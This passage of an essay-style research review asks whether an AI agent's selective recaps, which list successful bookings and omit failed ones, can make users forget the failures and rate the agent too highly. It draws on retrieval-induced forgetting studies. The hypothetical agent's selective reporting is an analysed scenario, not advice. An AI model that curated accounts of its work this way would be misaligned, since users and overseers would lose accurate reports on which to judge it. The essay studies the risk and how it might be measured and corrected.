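# Selective Recaps and Forgetting: Can an AI Agent's Reminders of Its Successes Bias Users' Later Ratings?

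## What the experiments on selective remembering measure, and how an agent's recap resembles them

When people recall part of what they have learned, the related parts they did not recall become harder to remember later. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF). They have studied it since the 1990s, mostly with lists of words, though *A review of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm, Angello and colleagues, 2015) also covers eyewitness memory, autobiographical memory and social cognition. RIF may matter for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or paying bills on someone's behalf, because agents report on their own work. Suppose an agent sends its user a recap of completed work that includes the successes and omits the failures, and weeks later the user gives a delayed rating, which is based on memory. The recap could have made the failures harder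 to remember than they would otherwise have been, and so improved the rating. No published experiment appears to have tested this whole sequence, so the evidence has to come from studies of its separate steps, and most of those studies don't involve AI.

Users are asked late because consequences take time to show. A hotel that looked like a bargain in March may turn out in May to be next to a building site. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on the user's prediction of how things will turn out, which the AI system's own output can sway. They propose showing raters simulated consequences first. Those raters have the outcome in front of them, whereas a user who rates an agent from memory must rely on what they happen to recall.

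### The 1994 experiment

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, designed the procedure that most later studies copy. Thirty-six psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, first studied pairs of words, each a category and one of its members, such as Fruit–Orange or Tree–Hickory. The booklet contained 48 experimental pairs, six from each of eight categories, and 12 filler pairs, with the categories mixed together. The students had five seconds to study each pair.

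The students then did retrieval practice, which means bringing a learned item back to mind, usually from a cue. They practiced half the words from half the categories, which came to three words in each of four categories, or twelve in all. Each page showed a category and the first two letters of a word (Fruit Or___), and they had ten seconds to produce the word they had studied. They practiced each word three times, at widening intervals. After 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task, they took a surprise memory test. Each page showed one category name, and they had 30 seconds to write down every word from that category that they had seen at any stage.

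This procedure sorts the 48 words into three groups. If a student practiced "orange", it is a rehearsed item, which the literature writes Rp+. "Banana", in the same category but never practiced, is a related unmentioned item, or Rp−. "Hickory", if the student practiced no trees, is an unrelated unmentioned item, or Nrp, and the Nrp words supply the baseline. On the final test the students recalled 73.6% of the Rp+ words, 48.4% of the Nrp words and 37.5% of the Rp− words. Two subtractions then give the two quantities of interest, in percentage points:

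- Practice effect = Rp+ minus Nrp = 73.6 − 48.4 = 25.2
- RIF = Nrp minus Rp− = 48.4 − 37.5 = 10.9

The students had studied each Rp− and Nrp word once, for five seconds. The two sets differed only in that the students then practiced other words from the Rp− words' categories. The Rp− words were not simply harder, because Anderson and colleagues rotated the materials so that every word served in every role equally often across students.

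Recall fell 15.7 points below baseline for words that come readily to mind as members of their category (orange for fruit), and 6.3 points for more obscure ones (hickory for tree). Students who write down whatever they remember tend to start with the practiced words, which may interfere with recalling the others. So in a second experiment, with 48 students, Anderson and colleagues gave two letters of every word at the final test and controlled the order. The overall loss shrank to about four points (73% against 68.8%), which was not statistically reliable. There was no loss for the obscure words. Recall of the readily remembered ones still fell by 8 points, and by 7.6 when they were tested before the practiced words, so early answers cannot explain the whole effect. A user asked for an overall opinion of an agent gets no two-letter hints, so in this respect the task is closer to the first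 experiment's open-ended test.

The basic result has held up, though the effect was somewhat smaller. Loprinzi, Shopeju and Storm (2026), in *Temporal effects of exercise on retrieval-induced forgetting*, ran the word-list task with 372 young adults and found RIF of 6.9 points. On a second test, 25 or 45 minutes after the first, RIF had fallen to 4.6 points, mainly because participants recalled words they had missed the first time. "Forgetting" in this literature therefore means failing to recall an item on a particular test, though the memory may remain.

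### The same design with travel bookings and invoices

Suppose an assistant has made ten travel bookings for its user, of which six went well and four went wrong, and has also handled ten invoices. Its recap lists only the six good bookings. The work then falls into the three groups as follows.

| Group | In the 1994 experiment | In the example | Recall in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed (Rp+) | Practiced words | Six successful bookings | 73.6% |
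| Related unmentioned (Rp−) | Unpracticed words from the same categories | Four failed bookings | 37.5% |
| Unrelated unmentioned (Nrp) | Words from categories with no practice | Ten invoices | 48.4% |

The agent's recap differs from the experiments in several ways. The students had to recall the practiced words themselves, while the user only reads about the good bookings. Whether reading triggers the same process is a separate question, as is whether one person's selective account can trigger it in a listener, an effect known as socially shared RIF. The experimenters also decided what counted as a category, but a user may group the work by trip or by month. An invoice for the Lisbon hotel would then be related to the Lisbon flight, and the ten invoices would no longer be an unrelated set. Finally, the words left unpracticed in 1994 were chosen by rotation, while the agent leaves out the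 four bookings because they failed.

*Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018) reports an experiment that resembles a recap much more closely than word-list experiments do. It tested whether an end-of-day review of photographs could help people remember their day. Eighty students at the University of Essex took a campus tour on which a guide pointed out six objects at each location and made a remark about each ("There are 72 identical benches on campus"). Half of the students then saw photographs of half the objects from half the locations, and tried to name each object and recall the remark about it. About 15 minutes later, all the students tried to list the objects at each location. Those who had done the review recalled 79.8% of the reviewed objects, 59.7% of the objects from locations not in the review, and 52.9% of the unreviewed objects from locations in the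 review. The practice effect was therefore 20.1 points, and RIF was 6.8 points.

In a second version of the study, people found and photographed objects of their own choosing in the morning ("something orange", "something with stripes") and reviewed some of the photographs in the afternoon. RIF was 14.5 points. So the effect can occur for things people did themselves a few hours earlier, as well as for word pairs in a booklet. But the students in both studies had to recall something about each photograph, and a computer picked the photographs regardless of whether they flattered anyone.

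### Three things a recap could do to the ten bookings

A user who reads the recap and later remembers mostly good bookings might do so for any of three reasons. The recap may have strengthened the user's memory of the successes, which is the practice effect. The user may have forgotten the failures at the ordinary rate, as they would have with no recap. Or the recap may have made the user forget more of the failures than they would have without it, and only this third effect is retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF).

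Ordinary fading can be the largest of the three. Cinel and colleagues tested the same students again a week after the tour. In the review group, recall of objects from the locations outside the review had dropped from 59.7% to 44.1%. RIF played no part in this 15.6-point loss, since those objects were the baseline. Recall of the related unmentioned objects was 40.4%, and the 3.7-point gap between the two was no longer statistically reliable. All the students had also taken the first test, which may have slowed the fading. A user who can name only one of four failed bookings after a month may have forgotten the others through ordinary fading, not because of the recap.

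The practice effect can also cause much of the distortion that one might attribute to RIF. As an illustration, if the 1994 recall rates applied to the bookings, a user who saw no recap would recall 48.4% of both kinds, or about 2.9 successes and 1.9 failures. Failures would make up 40% of the recalled bookings, the same share as in the true record. If the recap only strengthened the successes, the user would recall 4.4 successes and 1.9 failures, and the share of failures would drop to about 30%. With RIF added, the user would recall 1.5 failures, and their share would drop to about 25%. Roughly two thirds of the distortion would therefore come from the successes being easier to recall. The campus-tour rates produce a smaller distortion with the same pattern: the share of failures would be 40% with no recap, 33% with strengthening alone, and 31% with RIF added.

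The user's picture of the agent is rosier either way, but the distinction affects both how to interpret a study and how to correct the bias. If a study finds that users remember more successes after a flattering recap, that result alone does not show RIF, though it is easy to describe it as the recap making people forget. If the failures are as easy to recall as before and only outnumbered, asking the user directly about bookings that went wrong should bring them up. If RIF has made them harder to recall, the same question may bring up fewer of them than it would have without the recap.

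### What to compare the failures with

The standard baseline is the user's own recall of unrelated items, so in the example RIF would be the recall rate for invoices minus the recall rate for failed bookings. This comparison works only if the two sets were equally memorable to begin with. The 1994 experiments dealt with this by rotating the words. Researchers can't rotate an agent's results in the same way, because a failed booking cannot serve as a successful one for half of the users. A missed flight is also probably much more memorable than an invoice that went through without trouble.

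In the word-list study by Loprinzi and colleagues, a mismatched baseline would have made forgetting look like a gain. Participants practiced less common members of a category but not the common ones. Because the two kinds of word differed from the start, the researchers kept a baseline for each. Averaged over both tests, participants recalled 38.2% of the related unmentioned words and 44.1% of the equally common words in categories without practice, which is RIF of about six points. They recalled 24.5% of the less common words in those same unpracticed categories, so against that baseline the unmentioned words would seem to have gained almost 14 points. Likewise, four failed bookings should be compared with failed invoices, and if all ten invoices went through, the example has no proper baseline.

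Cinel and colleagues made a like-with-like comparison of this kind in one of their later photograph experiments. Participants marked some of their own pictures as ones they would like to forget. When the review skipped a category, they recalled 47.1% of its marked items. When the review covered other items from the category, they recalled 39.4% or 35.7%, depending on how the review was arranged. The effect was weaker when the final test gave two-letter hints. Recall fell from 43.3% to 36.7% under one arrangement, just short of statistical significance, and did not fall under the other. The participants chose for themselves what to leave out, which an agent's user does not, but comparing unwanted items in reviewed and unreviewed categories is still the right comparison.

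Someone deciding whether agents should send selective recaps needs to know what users would remember after a selective recap, after no recap, and after a complete one. Even a well-matched baseline of unrelated items is a fair stand-in for "no recap" only if practice in one category doesn't affect memory for the others, as is usually assumed. The campus tour study allows a rough check of this assumption because half of the students did no review. They recalled 63.5% of the objects, while the review group recalled 59.7% of the objects at locations they hadn't reviewed. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. If the difference is real, selective review lowered recall of the unreviewed objects at reviewed locations by 10.6 percentage points, rather than the 6.8 points measured against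 the usual baseline.

In *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting*, Bäuml and Kliegl (2025) treat the "no recap" comparison as the one that matters in a classroom. A teacher who asks about only part of a new topic right after introducing it may leave students remembering the rest worse than if she had asked nothing. Bäuml and Kliegl describe a 2023 experiment by Kriechbaum and Bäuml that measured this directly, using a control condition in which participants did an unrelated task instead of practice. Compared with that control, selective practice caused forgetting of the unpracticed material when it came two minutes after study, but not after eight minutes or more.

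The comparison with a complete recap gives by far the biggest gap, and RIF accounts for the smaller part of it. At the 1994 recall rates, rehearsing a failed booking instead of leaving it unmentioned would raise the chance of recalling it from 37.5% to 73.6%. Of those 36 points, 25 come from the practice effect and 11 from avoiding RIF. The true gap is probably smaller, since practice helps each item less when it covers more of them. Cinel and colleagues found a practice effect of 37.4 points when people practiced one word in a category of six, and 20.8 when they practiced five.

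However, a complete recap may not need to cover the failures as fully as the successes. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that RIF disappeared when participants occasionally saw the unpracticed items again during the practice phase. If this carries over to agents, a recap that described the six good bookings at length and briefly listed the four bad ones among them would still favor the successes, but it would not make the failures harder to recall than the invoices.

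## The view that rehearsing successes suppresses memory of related failures

A selective recap looks most harmful on the inhibition account of RIF, which Anderson, Bjork, Storm and other memory researchers have developed. On this account, inhibition makes a memory itself less accessible, whatever cue a person later uses to look for it. If the account is right and applies to people who read a recap, a list of six good bookings would make the four bad ones harder to recall even when somebody asks about them directly.

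### How recalling one memory could suppress another

In the 1994 experiment, a student sees Fruit Or___ and tries to complete the word "orange". The category name also brings to mind other fruits on the list, such as "banana", which compete with "orange". The student has to suppress these competitors to recall "orange". The suppression persists, so when the student tries to list all the fruits 20 minutes later, "banana" is harder to recall than a word that never competed. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, describe this suppression as temporary and adaptive because it helps people find the memory they need at that moment. They use "inhibition" to mean a mental process, without implying anything about individual nerve cells.

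Practice could also cause forgetting without any suppression, by making "orange" so strong that it gets in the way of "banana", and psychologists still disagree about which explanation is correct. In 2003 Anderson proposed four properties that RIF should have if inhibition causes it. As Cinel and colleagues summarize them, they are:

- Cue independence: a suppressed item should be harder to recall from any cue, including one that played no part in the practice.
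- Retrieval specificity: only an attempt to recall an item should suppress its competitors, so simply seeing the item again should not.
- Interference dependence: the items that compete most strongly during practice should suffer the most forgetting.
- Strength independence: the amount of forgetting should not depend on how much stronger the practiced items have become.

The best-known evidence for cue independence is a 1995 experiment by Anderson and Spellman, which Cinel and colleagues describe. People studied pairs such as Red–Blood, Red–Tomato and Food–Strawberry. Practice at recalling "blood" lowered their later recall of "tomato", as expected, but also of "strawberry" from the cue "food". Strawberries are red, so "strawberry" could have competed with "blood" during practice even though people had studied it only with "food". A stronger link between "red" and "blood" would not explain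 why "food" became a worse cue.

The 1994 results fit interference dependence, because recall fell more for words that come readily to mind than for obscure ones. As for strength independence, researchers have found RIF even when practice strengthened none of the competing items. Cinel and colleagues ran a word-list experiment with 80 students, half of whom practiced each word three times and half six times. The extra practice raised the practice effect from 27.9 to 37.5 points. RIF was 5.2 points with three attempts and 8.2 with six, but that difference was well within chance. Strength independence predicts this result, though Cinel and colleagues advise caution about such null results, because groups of 40 are too small to detect moderate differences.

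Interference dependence is the most worrying of these properties for an agent's user. A missed flight is likely to come to mind whenever the user thinks about travel bookings, so it would compete with the good bookings and be suppressed the most. On this account, serious failures are vulnerable to suppression because they are memorable. Cue independence would make the loss hard to repair, since a user who could not recall the missed flight when asked about travel would do no better when asked what happened in March. And if strength independence holds, the recap could suppress memory of the failure without making the successes much more memorable.

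Because of retrieval specificity, however, the account predicts that merely showing the user the good bookings again will not make them forget the bad ones. The argument that recaps cause harm must therefore also assume that people recall the events themselves as they follow someone else's retelling.

### Forgetting in people who only listen

Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, provided the first evidence for this claim. Pairs of people studied the same material, then one person, the speaker, recalled part of it aloud while the other listened. Afterwards both took a memory test. The material was word pairs in the first experiment and stories in the second. In the third, the two people talked freely about what they had studied instead of doing controlled practice. In all three experiments, both listeners and speakers remembered unmentioned material less well when the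 speaker had recalled something related to it than when the speaker had not. Cuc and colleagues named the effect in listeners socially shared RIF.

The usual explanation is covert retrieval, silently recalling an event while someone else describes it. Brown, Kouri and Hirst (2012), in *Memory's Malleability*, propose that listeners retrieve the material along with the speaker, and so suppress the same competitors. The task in these experiments encourages covert retrieval. Cuc and colleagues asked listeners to monitor the speaker's recollections for accuracy, which requires a memory to compare them with, and *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction* presents this as the normal procedure in the field. The covert retrieval explanation predicts less forgetting in listeners who attend only to the speaker's manner, such as how fluently the words come, because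 they don't need to retrieve the memory. A user who checks a recap against what they asked for resembles the listener who monitors accuracy, while a user who glances at it to see whether the agent sounds competent is more like the listener who attends to manner.

Hearing someone recall part of a list can make listeners much worse at recalling the rest. Abel and Bäuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, tested 128 students in pairs on lists of 15 unrelated nouns. When speakers began the test with five target words, they recalled 35.6% of them. When speakers began with the other ten words and listeners then tried to recall the five targets, the listeners recalled 16.3%. Part of the gap may reflect the listeners' extra wait of about 80 seconds, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no separate set of unrelated items as a baseline. The listeners also took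 the test immediately after hearing the speaker, whereas an agent's user may give a rating weeks after the recap. In another condition, where the students had reason to put the list out of mind before the test, hearing the speaker improved listeners' recall.

This kind of forgetting can occur even when speaker and listener have not been through exactly the same events. Brown and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Coman, Manier and Hirst in which pairs of strangers who had been living in New York on September 11, 2001 talked about their memories of that day. Listeners later had more trouble recalling unmentioned details of their own day that were related to what the speaker had mentioned. This makes it somewhat easier to believe that an agent's reminders could have the same effect on a user, because an agent's record of a trip (the reservation, the price, the confirmation) also differs from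 the user's experience of taking it.

The speaker's identity may also affect forgetting. According to Brown and colleagues, Barber and Mather found more forgetting when speaker and listener were of the same gender, which may mean that people recall along more readily with someone they feel close to. If so, an agent might have less effect than a friend. But in group conversations, the person who talks most tends to shape what the group later remembers, more so than someone the group regards as an expert. An agent that writes a recap does all of the talking, which could increase its influence. However, the research on dominant talkers examines how groups converge on a shared version of events, and doesn't isolate the forgetting of what the talkers left out.

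An agent also lacks a body and usually a face, and the evidence on whether this matters is inconsistent. *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?* compared live speakers with speakers on video and found socially shared RIF in both cases, with no significant difference. The researchers had arranged the video so that the speaker seemed to make eye contact, and they suspect that seeing a human figure was important. Their result conflicts with an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, who found the forgetting only when the speaker was physically present.

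The experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to reading a recap, because the participants saw only text. Twenty-eight students in Tianjin studied categorized word lists. In one part of the experiment, the researchers told them that their screens would show the answers of another student doing the practice task on a second computer. The participants judged whether each word had been on the list they studied. They later showed socially shared RIF, so text on a screen can be enough to cause it. But they believed that a person was producing the answers, saw each word pair six times, and had to make judgments that were themselves small memory tests. A user who reads "Hotel in Lisbon booked" does not have to make such a judgment.

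Chen and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity, where the parallel between speakers and listeners was weaker. When people repeatedly recall the same items themselves, a signal over the front of the brain that researchers associate with competing memories becomes smaller, which suggests that those memories have already been suppressed. In a second experiment, with 28 other students, Chen and colleagues found no significant decline of this kind in people who watched someone else's answers. With so few participants, a real decline could have gone undetected. Chen and colleagues favor inhibition as the explanation for their results, but they acknowledge that neither recall rates nor brain recordings of this sort can settle whether it is correct.

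Coman, one of the researchers behind the work on listeners, has recommended using the effect deliberately. In Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016), he advises policymakers who want to get rid of a misconception to keep repeating accurate information related to it. He says people will pass that information on to one another and probably forget the misconception. The proposed mechanism doesn't require the forgotten belief to be false, so repeating true statements about an agent's successes could make users forget a related failure, even though every sentence in the recaps would be accurate. However, Coman's advice relies on people talking to each other about the topic, which users may not do with a recap of their invoices.

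Users can also recall the failures without the agent's help. *Toward a Science of Silence* (Stone, Coman and colleagues, 2012) classifies silences about the past by whether the unmentioned memory is related to what people mention, whether the silence is intentional, and whether someone silently remembers the unmentioned thing anyway. When an agent lists bookings but omits the failed ones, the silence is clearly related. The agent's intent probably makes little difference to the user's memory. But a user who reads the list and thinks "what about the flight to Porto?" has recalled the failure, and may remember it better as a result.

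### Photo reviews of a person's own day

The photo reviews that Cinel and colleagues studied most closely resemble a digital recap. After the campus tour, the students in the review group saw each photograph for ten seconds, with the location and two letters of the object's name ("Library Pr___" for a printer), and tried to say the name and the guide's remark aloud. The other students browsed the internet instead.

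In the scavenger hunts, where students chose their own objects, each student spent up to two hours photographing six objects for each of ten categories and recording a spoken comment about each one. The camera app hid the pictures, so nobody could look through them before the review that afternoon. In the review, students saw each selected photograph several times, again for ten seconds, and had to name the object and repeat their comment. The final test gave them only the name of a category or location. Their recall rates were as follows, with 40 students in each row.

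| Event and review | Time before review | Reviewed (Rp+) | Unrelated, not reviewed (Nrp) | Related, not reviewed (Rp−) | RIF in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus tour, three of six objects reviewed | Session after the tour | 79.8% | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 |
| Hunt, three of six reviewed | At least 2 hours | 79.8% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 14.5 |
| Hunt, one of six reviewed | At least 2 hours | 85.0% | 64.4% | 64.3% | 0.1 |
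| Hunt, five of six reviewed | At least 2 hours | 76.6% | 68.1% | 55.0% | 13.1 |

The last two rows come from an experiment on how much of a category a review should cover. When students reviewed a single photograph from a category six times, they forgot none of the others. When they reviewed five photographs three times each, recall of the sixth fell by 13.1 points. Cinel and colleagues had found the same pattern with word lists, where 120 students practiced one, three or five words out of six. RIF was 4.0, 6.3 and 20.2 points respectively, though the 4.0 was not statistically significant. Category size seemed to matter less. With three practiced words, RIF was 3.1 points in categories of six and 6.4 in categories of twelve, which is not a reliable difference.

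If this result carries over to agents' recaps, the isolated failure of a mostly reliable agent would be especially easy to forget. When an agent completes nine bookings and fails at one, its recap would be much like the review of five photographs out of six, with many rehearsed items and a single omission. An agent that failed half the time would benefit less, because it would have fewer successes to list for each failure it left out.

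Part of this pattern could come from the open-ended test, since students may write down the five reviewed items first. The researchers' last experiment helps check this because it gave students two letters of each object's name at the final test.

### When participants chose what to forget

In the last two experiments, the students decided which memories the review should help. They photographed nine objects in each of nine categories, then marked three photographs in each category to remember and three to forget, leaving three unmarked. For three of the categories, the computer's review covered only the photographs they wanted to remember, six times each. For another three, it covered those and the unmarked ones, three times each. It left out the remaining three categories. In the first of these experiments, 80 students had the review about three hours after the first session and took the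 open-ended test. In the second, 40 students had the review in the afternoon of the same day as the first session and took the test with two-letter cues. In the table, an asterisk marks photographs the students reviewed.

| Test and type of photograph | No review of the category | Review of "remember" only | Review of "remember" and unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended: remember | 60.4% | 77.1%* | 65.9%* |
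| Open-ended: unmarked | 47.9% | 44.6% | 61.4%* |
| Open-ended: forget | 47.1% | 39.4% | 35.7% |
| Two-letter cues: remember | 51.4% | 68.9%* | 65.3%* |
| Two-letter cues: unmarked | 50.6% | 44.7% | 63.9%* |
| Two-letter cues: forget | 43.3% | 46.4% | 36.7% |

On the open-ended test, wanting to forget a photograph did not by itself affect recall. In categories without a review, students recalled 47.1% of the photographs they had marked "forget" and 47.9% of the unmarked ones. The forgetting appeared only after they had reviewed other photographs from the same category, so the review seems to have caused it.

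The evidence from two-letter cues is weaker than it first appears. Cinel and colleagues emphasize that people recalled 36.7% of "forget" photographs after the broader review, but 50.6% of unmarked photographs without a review. This 13.9-point difference is statistically significant, but it combines the effect of the review with any difference between the photographs people chose to forget and those they left unmarked. More than half of it, 7.3 points, was present in the categories that nobody reviewed. Among "forget" photographs alone, recall was 6.6 points lower after the review than without one, a difference that fell just short of significance.

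The same experiment does support the idea that reviewing more items causes more forgetting. Students made 18 recall attempts per category, spread over either six photographs or three. They then recalled 36.7% of the "forget" photographs if they had reviewed six others, and 46.4% if they had reviewed three. The test's letter cues and random order rule out the explanation that students simply wrote down the reviewed objects first. On the open-ended test, however, the corresponding figures were 35.7% and 39.4%, too close to distinguish.

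An agent's user presumably has no wish to forget a failed booking, so it matters whether people forget more when they want to. The unmarked photographs provide some evidence, since the narrower review also left them out. On the open-ended test, recall fell by 3.3 points for these photographs, which was not significant, and by 7.7 points for the "forget" photographs. With two-letter cues, recall of the unmarked photographs fell by 5.9 points, again not significantly, while recall of the "forget" photographs rose slightly. The two experiments therefore don't show that a wish to forget is necessary, but they also don't show reliable forgetting of items that people felt neutral about.

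Repeating the review also made no reliable difference to recall. Half of the students who took the open-ended test did the review twice, about an hour and a half apart, and the rest did it once. If recaps work the same way, an agent that sent the same recap twice in an afternoon would gain little from the second one. This experiment cannot show whether the effects of recaps sent over several weeks would add up.

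### How a photo review differs from an agent's recap

Some features of these experiments carry over. In the hunts, the review came hours after the event, as an agent's evening summary might. The objects were also less neatly grouped than word lists, since some belonged to more than one category or were connected with one another. Earlier laboratory work suggested that such connections protect memories from RIF, but the forgetting still occurred. Across all six experiments, Cinel and colleagues put the average gain for reviewed items at about 25% and the average loss for related unreviewed items at about 8%. They recommend that users of such technology know about the loss, and suggest that designers could also build reviews to weaken memories that people no longer want.

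The largest difference is still that the students had to recall something about every photograph, whereas a user only reads. Cinel and colleagues suspect that this matters. They mention further laboratory work of their own in which, in some situations, RIF seemed to occur only when people had to recall the comment as well as the name. They think this is because trying to recall the comment takes people back to the original occasion, where the other objects compete for attention. In the experiments where the students chose what to forget, one review also required 18 minutes of continuous effort (108 ten-second presentations), whereas a user can read a list of six bookings in well under a minute.

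The objects, such as a printer and a bench, were also neutral, and the students had no reason to think about the bench again after they left the laboratory. A user whose booking failed may have to find another hotel, argue about a refund and tell friends what happened, all of which would rehearse the memory that the recap leaves out. Interference dependence predicts that such a strong memory would be suppressed more, but none of the photograph experiments tested this prediction with so much rehearsal.

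Finally, the students answered questions about one location or category at a time, whereas a user may have to rate an agent on everything it has done. Cinel and colleagues point out that a very general request, such as asking students to list everything they saw on campus, could have produced the opposite result. A reviewed object might have reminded students of a whole location they would otherwise have forgotten, and so of the objects there that the review had left out.

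## The view that rehearsed successes only make failures harder to reach

A user who cannot recall the missed flight may still have an intact memory of it. Several psychologists explain retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF) without suppression, and on their accounts the recap does not change the memory of the failure. Either the successes come to mind first and get in the way of recalling the failure, or the user thinks back to the wrong occasion, such as the evening of the recap instead of the trip. Like the inhibition account, both explanations predict that a user asked for a general opinion of the agent will give an overly favorable one, but they offer more reason to hope that it can be corrected.

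### Blocking and the ratio rule

Blocking is the failure to recall an item because a stronger item comes to mind first from the same cue. It belongs to an older tradition than inhibition. In *Rethinking inhibition theory* (2013), Raaijmakers and Jakab describe competition between memories as the standard textbook explanation of forgetting, and suppression as the recent alternative. Many models of competition use a ratio rule. Each time a person searches memory with a cue, such as "travel bookings", the chance of finding a particular item is:

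chance of finding the item = strength of its link to the cue ÷ summed strength of all items linked to the cue

Suppose the links between "travel bookings" and each of the ten bookings all start with a strength of 1. A search then has a 10% chance of finding the missed flight and a 40% chance of finding one of the four failures. If the recap triples the strength of the six successes, the total rises from 10 to 22 (6 × 3 + 4 × 1). The chance of finding the missed flight drops to 1 in 22, about 4.5%, even though its own link is as strong as before, and the chance of finding any failure drops to about 18%.

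People usually search more than once. *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting* (Raaijmakers, 2016) uses a model in which a person keeps searching until they find the item or reach a limit on attempts. After finding a memory, the person must also reconstruct the item from it. Success at this second step depends on the item's own strength, not its share of the total strength, so blocking affects only the first step. If the second step always succeeds, the user in the example has a 65% chance of recalling the missed flight within ten searches without a recap, and a 37% chance with one. With twenty searches, the chances rise to 88% and 61%, so a user who thinks for longer recovers some of the loss.

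Raaijmakers used the model to simulate 10,000 experiments with 32 participants each. Successful practice strengthened an item, and nothing suppressed its competitors. The simulated participants recalled 76.9% of the practiced items, 64.1% of the baseline items and 53.9% of the related unpracticed ones. RIF, the difference between the last two figures, was about 10 percentage points, close to the 10.9 points in the original 1994 experiment. Raaijmakers chose the model's settings to give realistic recall rates, so the match shows only that blocking could produce this much forgetting.

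Blocking can also be long-lasting. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that if practice strengthens a memory for a long time, that memory should keep blocking related ones. A recap that made the successes memorable for weeks could make the failures harder to recall throughout that time.

Blocking is a harder way to explain the results of restudy, in which people see an item again without having to recall it. In the standard finding, restudy improves later recall of the repeated items about as much as retrieval practice does, but it doesn't cause forgetting of related items. If strong items block weak ones, both methods should cause forgetting. Raaijmakers replies that the two methods could produce the same average recall but different amounts of blocking. Retrieval practice without feedback greatly strengthens the items a person manages to recall and leaves the others weak, while restudy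 strengthens every item a little. The very strong items would then cause much more blocking after retrieval practice. On this explanation, a user who only reads a list of good bookings should experience little blocking, because reading strengthens the memory of those bookings only a little.

### Thinking back to the wrong occasion

In *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context* (2013), Jonker, Seli and MacLeod proposed an explanation based on mental context, meaning the surroundings, task and train of thought that accompany an experience and later help people recall it. Recalling something tends to shift this context, so the practice session becomes a separate occasion from the original study session. At the final test, the word "fruit" takes people back to the more recent practice session, where "orange" appeared but "banana" did not. The word "tree", which was not part of the practice,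 takes them back to the study session, where they saw "hickory". Context therefore helps people recall baseline words such as "hickory", but not related unpracticed words such as "banana".

On this account, RIF occurs only if the context changes between study and practice and the test brings back the practice context. Jonker and colleagues tested both requirements with students at the University of Waterloo, using restudy in their first experiments to remove any need for suppression. Thirty students studied 48 category-and-member pairs, then read 12 of them aloud three times each. The final test gave the first letter of each word and asked for the unrepeated words first. The students recalled the related unrepeated words just as well as the baseline words.

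Another 30 students did the same, but between study and restudy they spent a minute imagining their parents' house and sketching its layout, a task that earlier research had found shifts people's mental context. These students did forget, and when Jonker and colleagues repeated the experiment, a new group recalled 54% of the related unrepeated words, compared with 63% of the matching baseline words. The inhibition account predicts no such loss after restudy.

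Other groups also imagined the house, but just before the test they spent three minutes answering questions about their arrival at the laboratory and the original study session. These groups showed no loss in recall of the related unrepeated words. In a replication of this version, participants recalled 56% of those words and 57% of the baseline words.

The last experiment, with 164 students, used ordinary retrieval practice. Each category appeared with a short video clip during study, such as a fire truck racing down a street, and the practiced categories appeared with a different clip during practice, such as a kitchen. At the test, half of the students saw the practice clips and showed clear RIF. The other half saw the study clips, and their remaining forgetting was small enough to be due to chance. The choice of clip affected only the related unpracticed words. If practice had suppressed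 these words outright, showing the study clips again should not have helped students recall them.

Defenders of inhibition have disputed this account. Buchli, Storm and Bjork reported in 2016 that changing mental context between study and restudy was not enough to cause forgetting, which conflicts with the Waterloo result. Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval*, point to experiments in which people practice by thinking up new members of a category instead of recalling those they studied. At the test, they know that only words from the study session count, so they have little reason to think back to the practice session. They still show about as much RIF as people in ordinary experiments. This is evidence that context is not the whole explanation, although Murayama and colleagues say only that the design reduces the influence of context, "at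 least in part".

The context account explains some results that inhibition has difficulty explaining. Jonker and MacLeod had earlier shown people a word they had studied, such as "dog", and asked them to name a type of dog. Since the word was already on the screen, "cat" and "horse" should not have competed with it, yet people later had trouble recalling the other pets. Raaijmakers and Jakab (2012), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting without competition*, also tested whether forgetting requires competition. According to Jonker and colleagues, people in the two experiments saw "peach" and had to recall its category, and they still forgot other fruits. In both cases people recalled something, which could have shifted their mental context, but they did not have to choose between competing members of the category.

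An agent's recap would often meet both of the context account's requirements. The user missed the flight at an airport and reads the recap at home that evening, so the context has changed. If the rating form later appears in the same app as the recap, it may remind the user of the recap rather than the airport. Just reading the recap could then make the missed flight harder to recall, as restudy impaired recall in the Waterloo experiments. Asking the user to think back to the trip before rating might prevent this. However, the laboratory reminder took three minutes of guided questions and came minutes after a single study session, whereas a user looking back over two months of bookings has many occasions to think back to.

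### A recap on the same screen as the rating form

So far, the recap has come some time before the rating. A company might also print it above the rating form, perhaps to help users remember what they are rating. Research on part-list cueing suggests that this could instead hinder their recall. In 1968, the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people study a list of words, then gave some of them part of the list to help them recall the rest. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who were given none of the list.

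One explanation, based on the ratio rule, is that the displayed words are strong because they are in view, so they keep coming to mind when the person searches for the others. Another, from Basden and Basden in the 1990s, is that people go through a list in an order of their own, and the displayed words disrupt it. Someone who would have remembered the bookings trip by trip might lose that order after reading six hotel confirmations listed alphabetically. According to Jonker and colleagues, inhibition was once an accepted explanation of part-list cueing too, but has fallen out of favor there. It still has defenders, including Bäuml and Aslan, who argued in 2004 that people silently retrieve the displayed words and so suppress the rest.

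If the displayed successes only interfere with recalling the failures while they are visible, removing them before asking for the rating should solve most of the problem. But if the user has already suppressed the failures while reading the list, removing it would come too late. A form that shows the complete record avoids the problem because the user does not have to recall the failures.

### What 512 samples show

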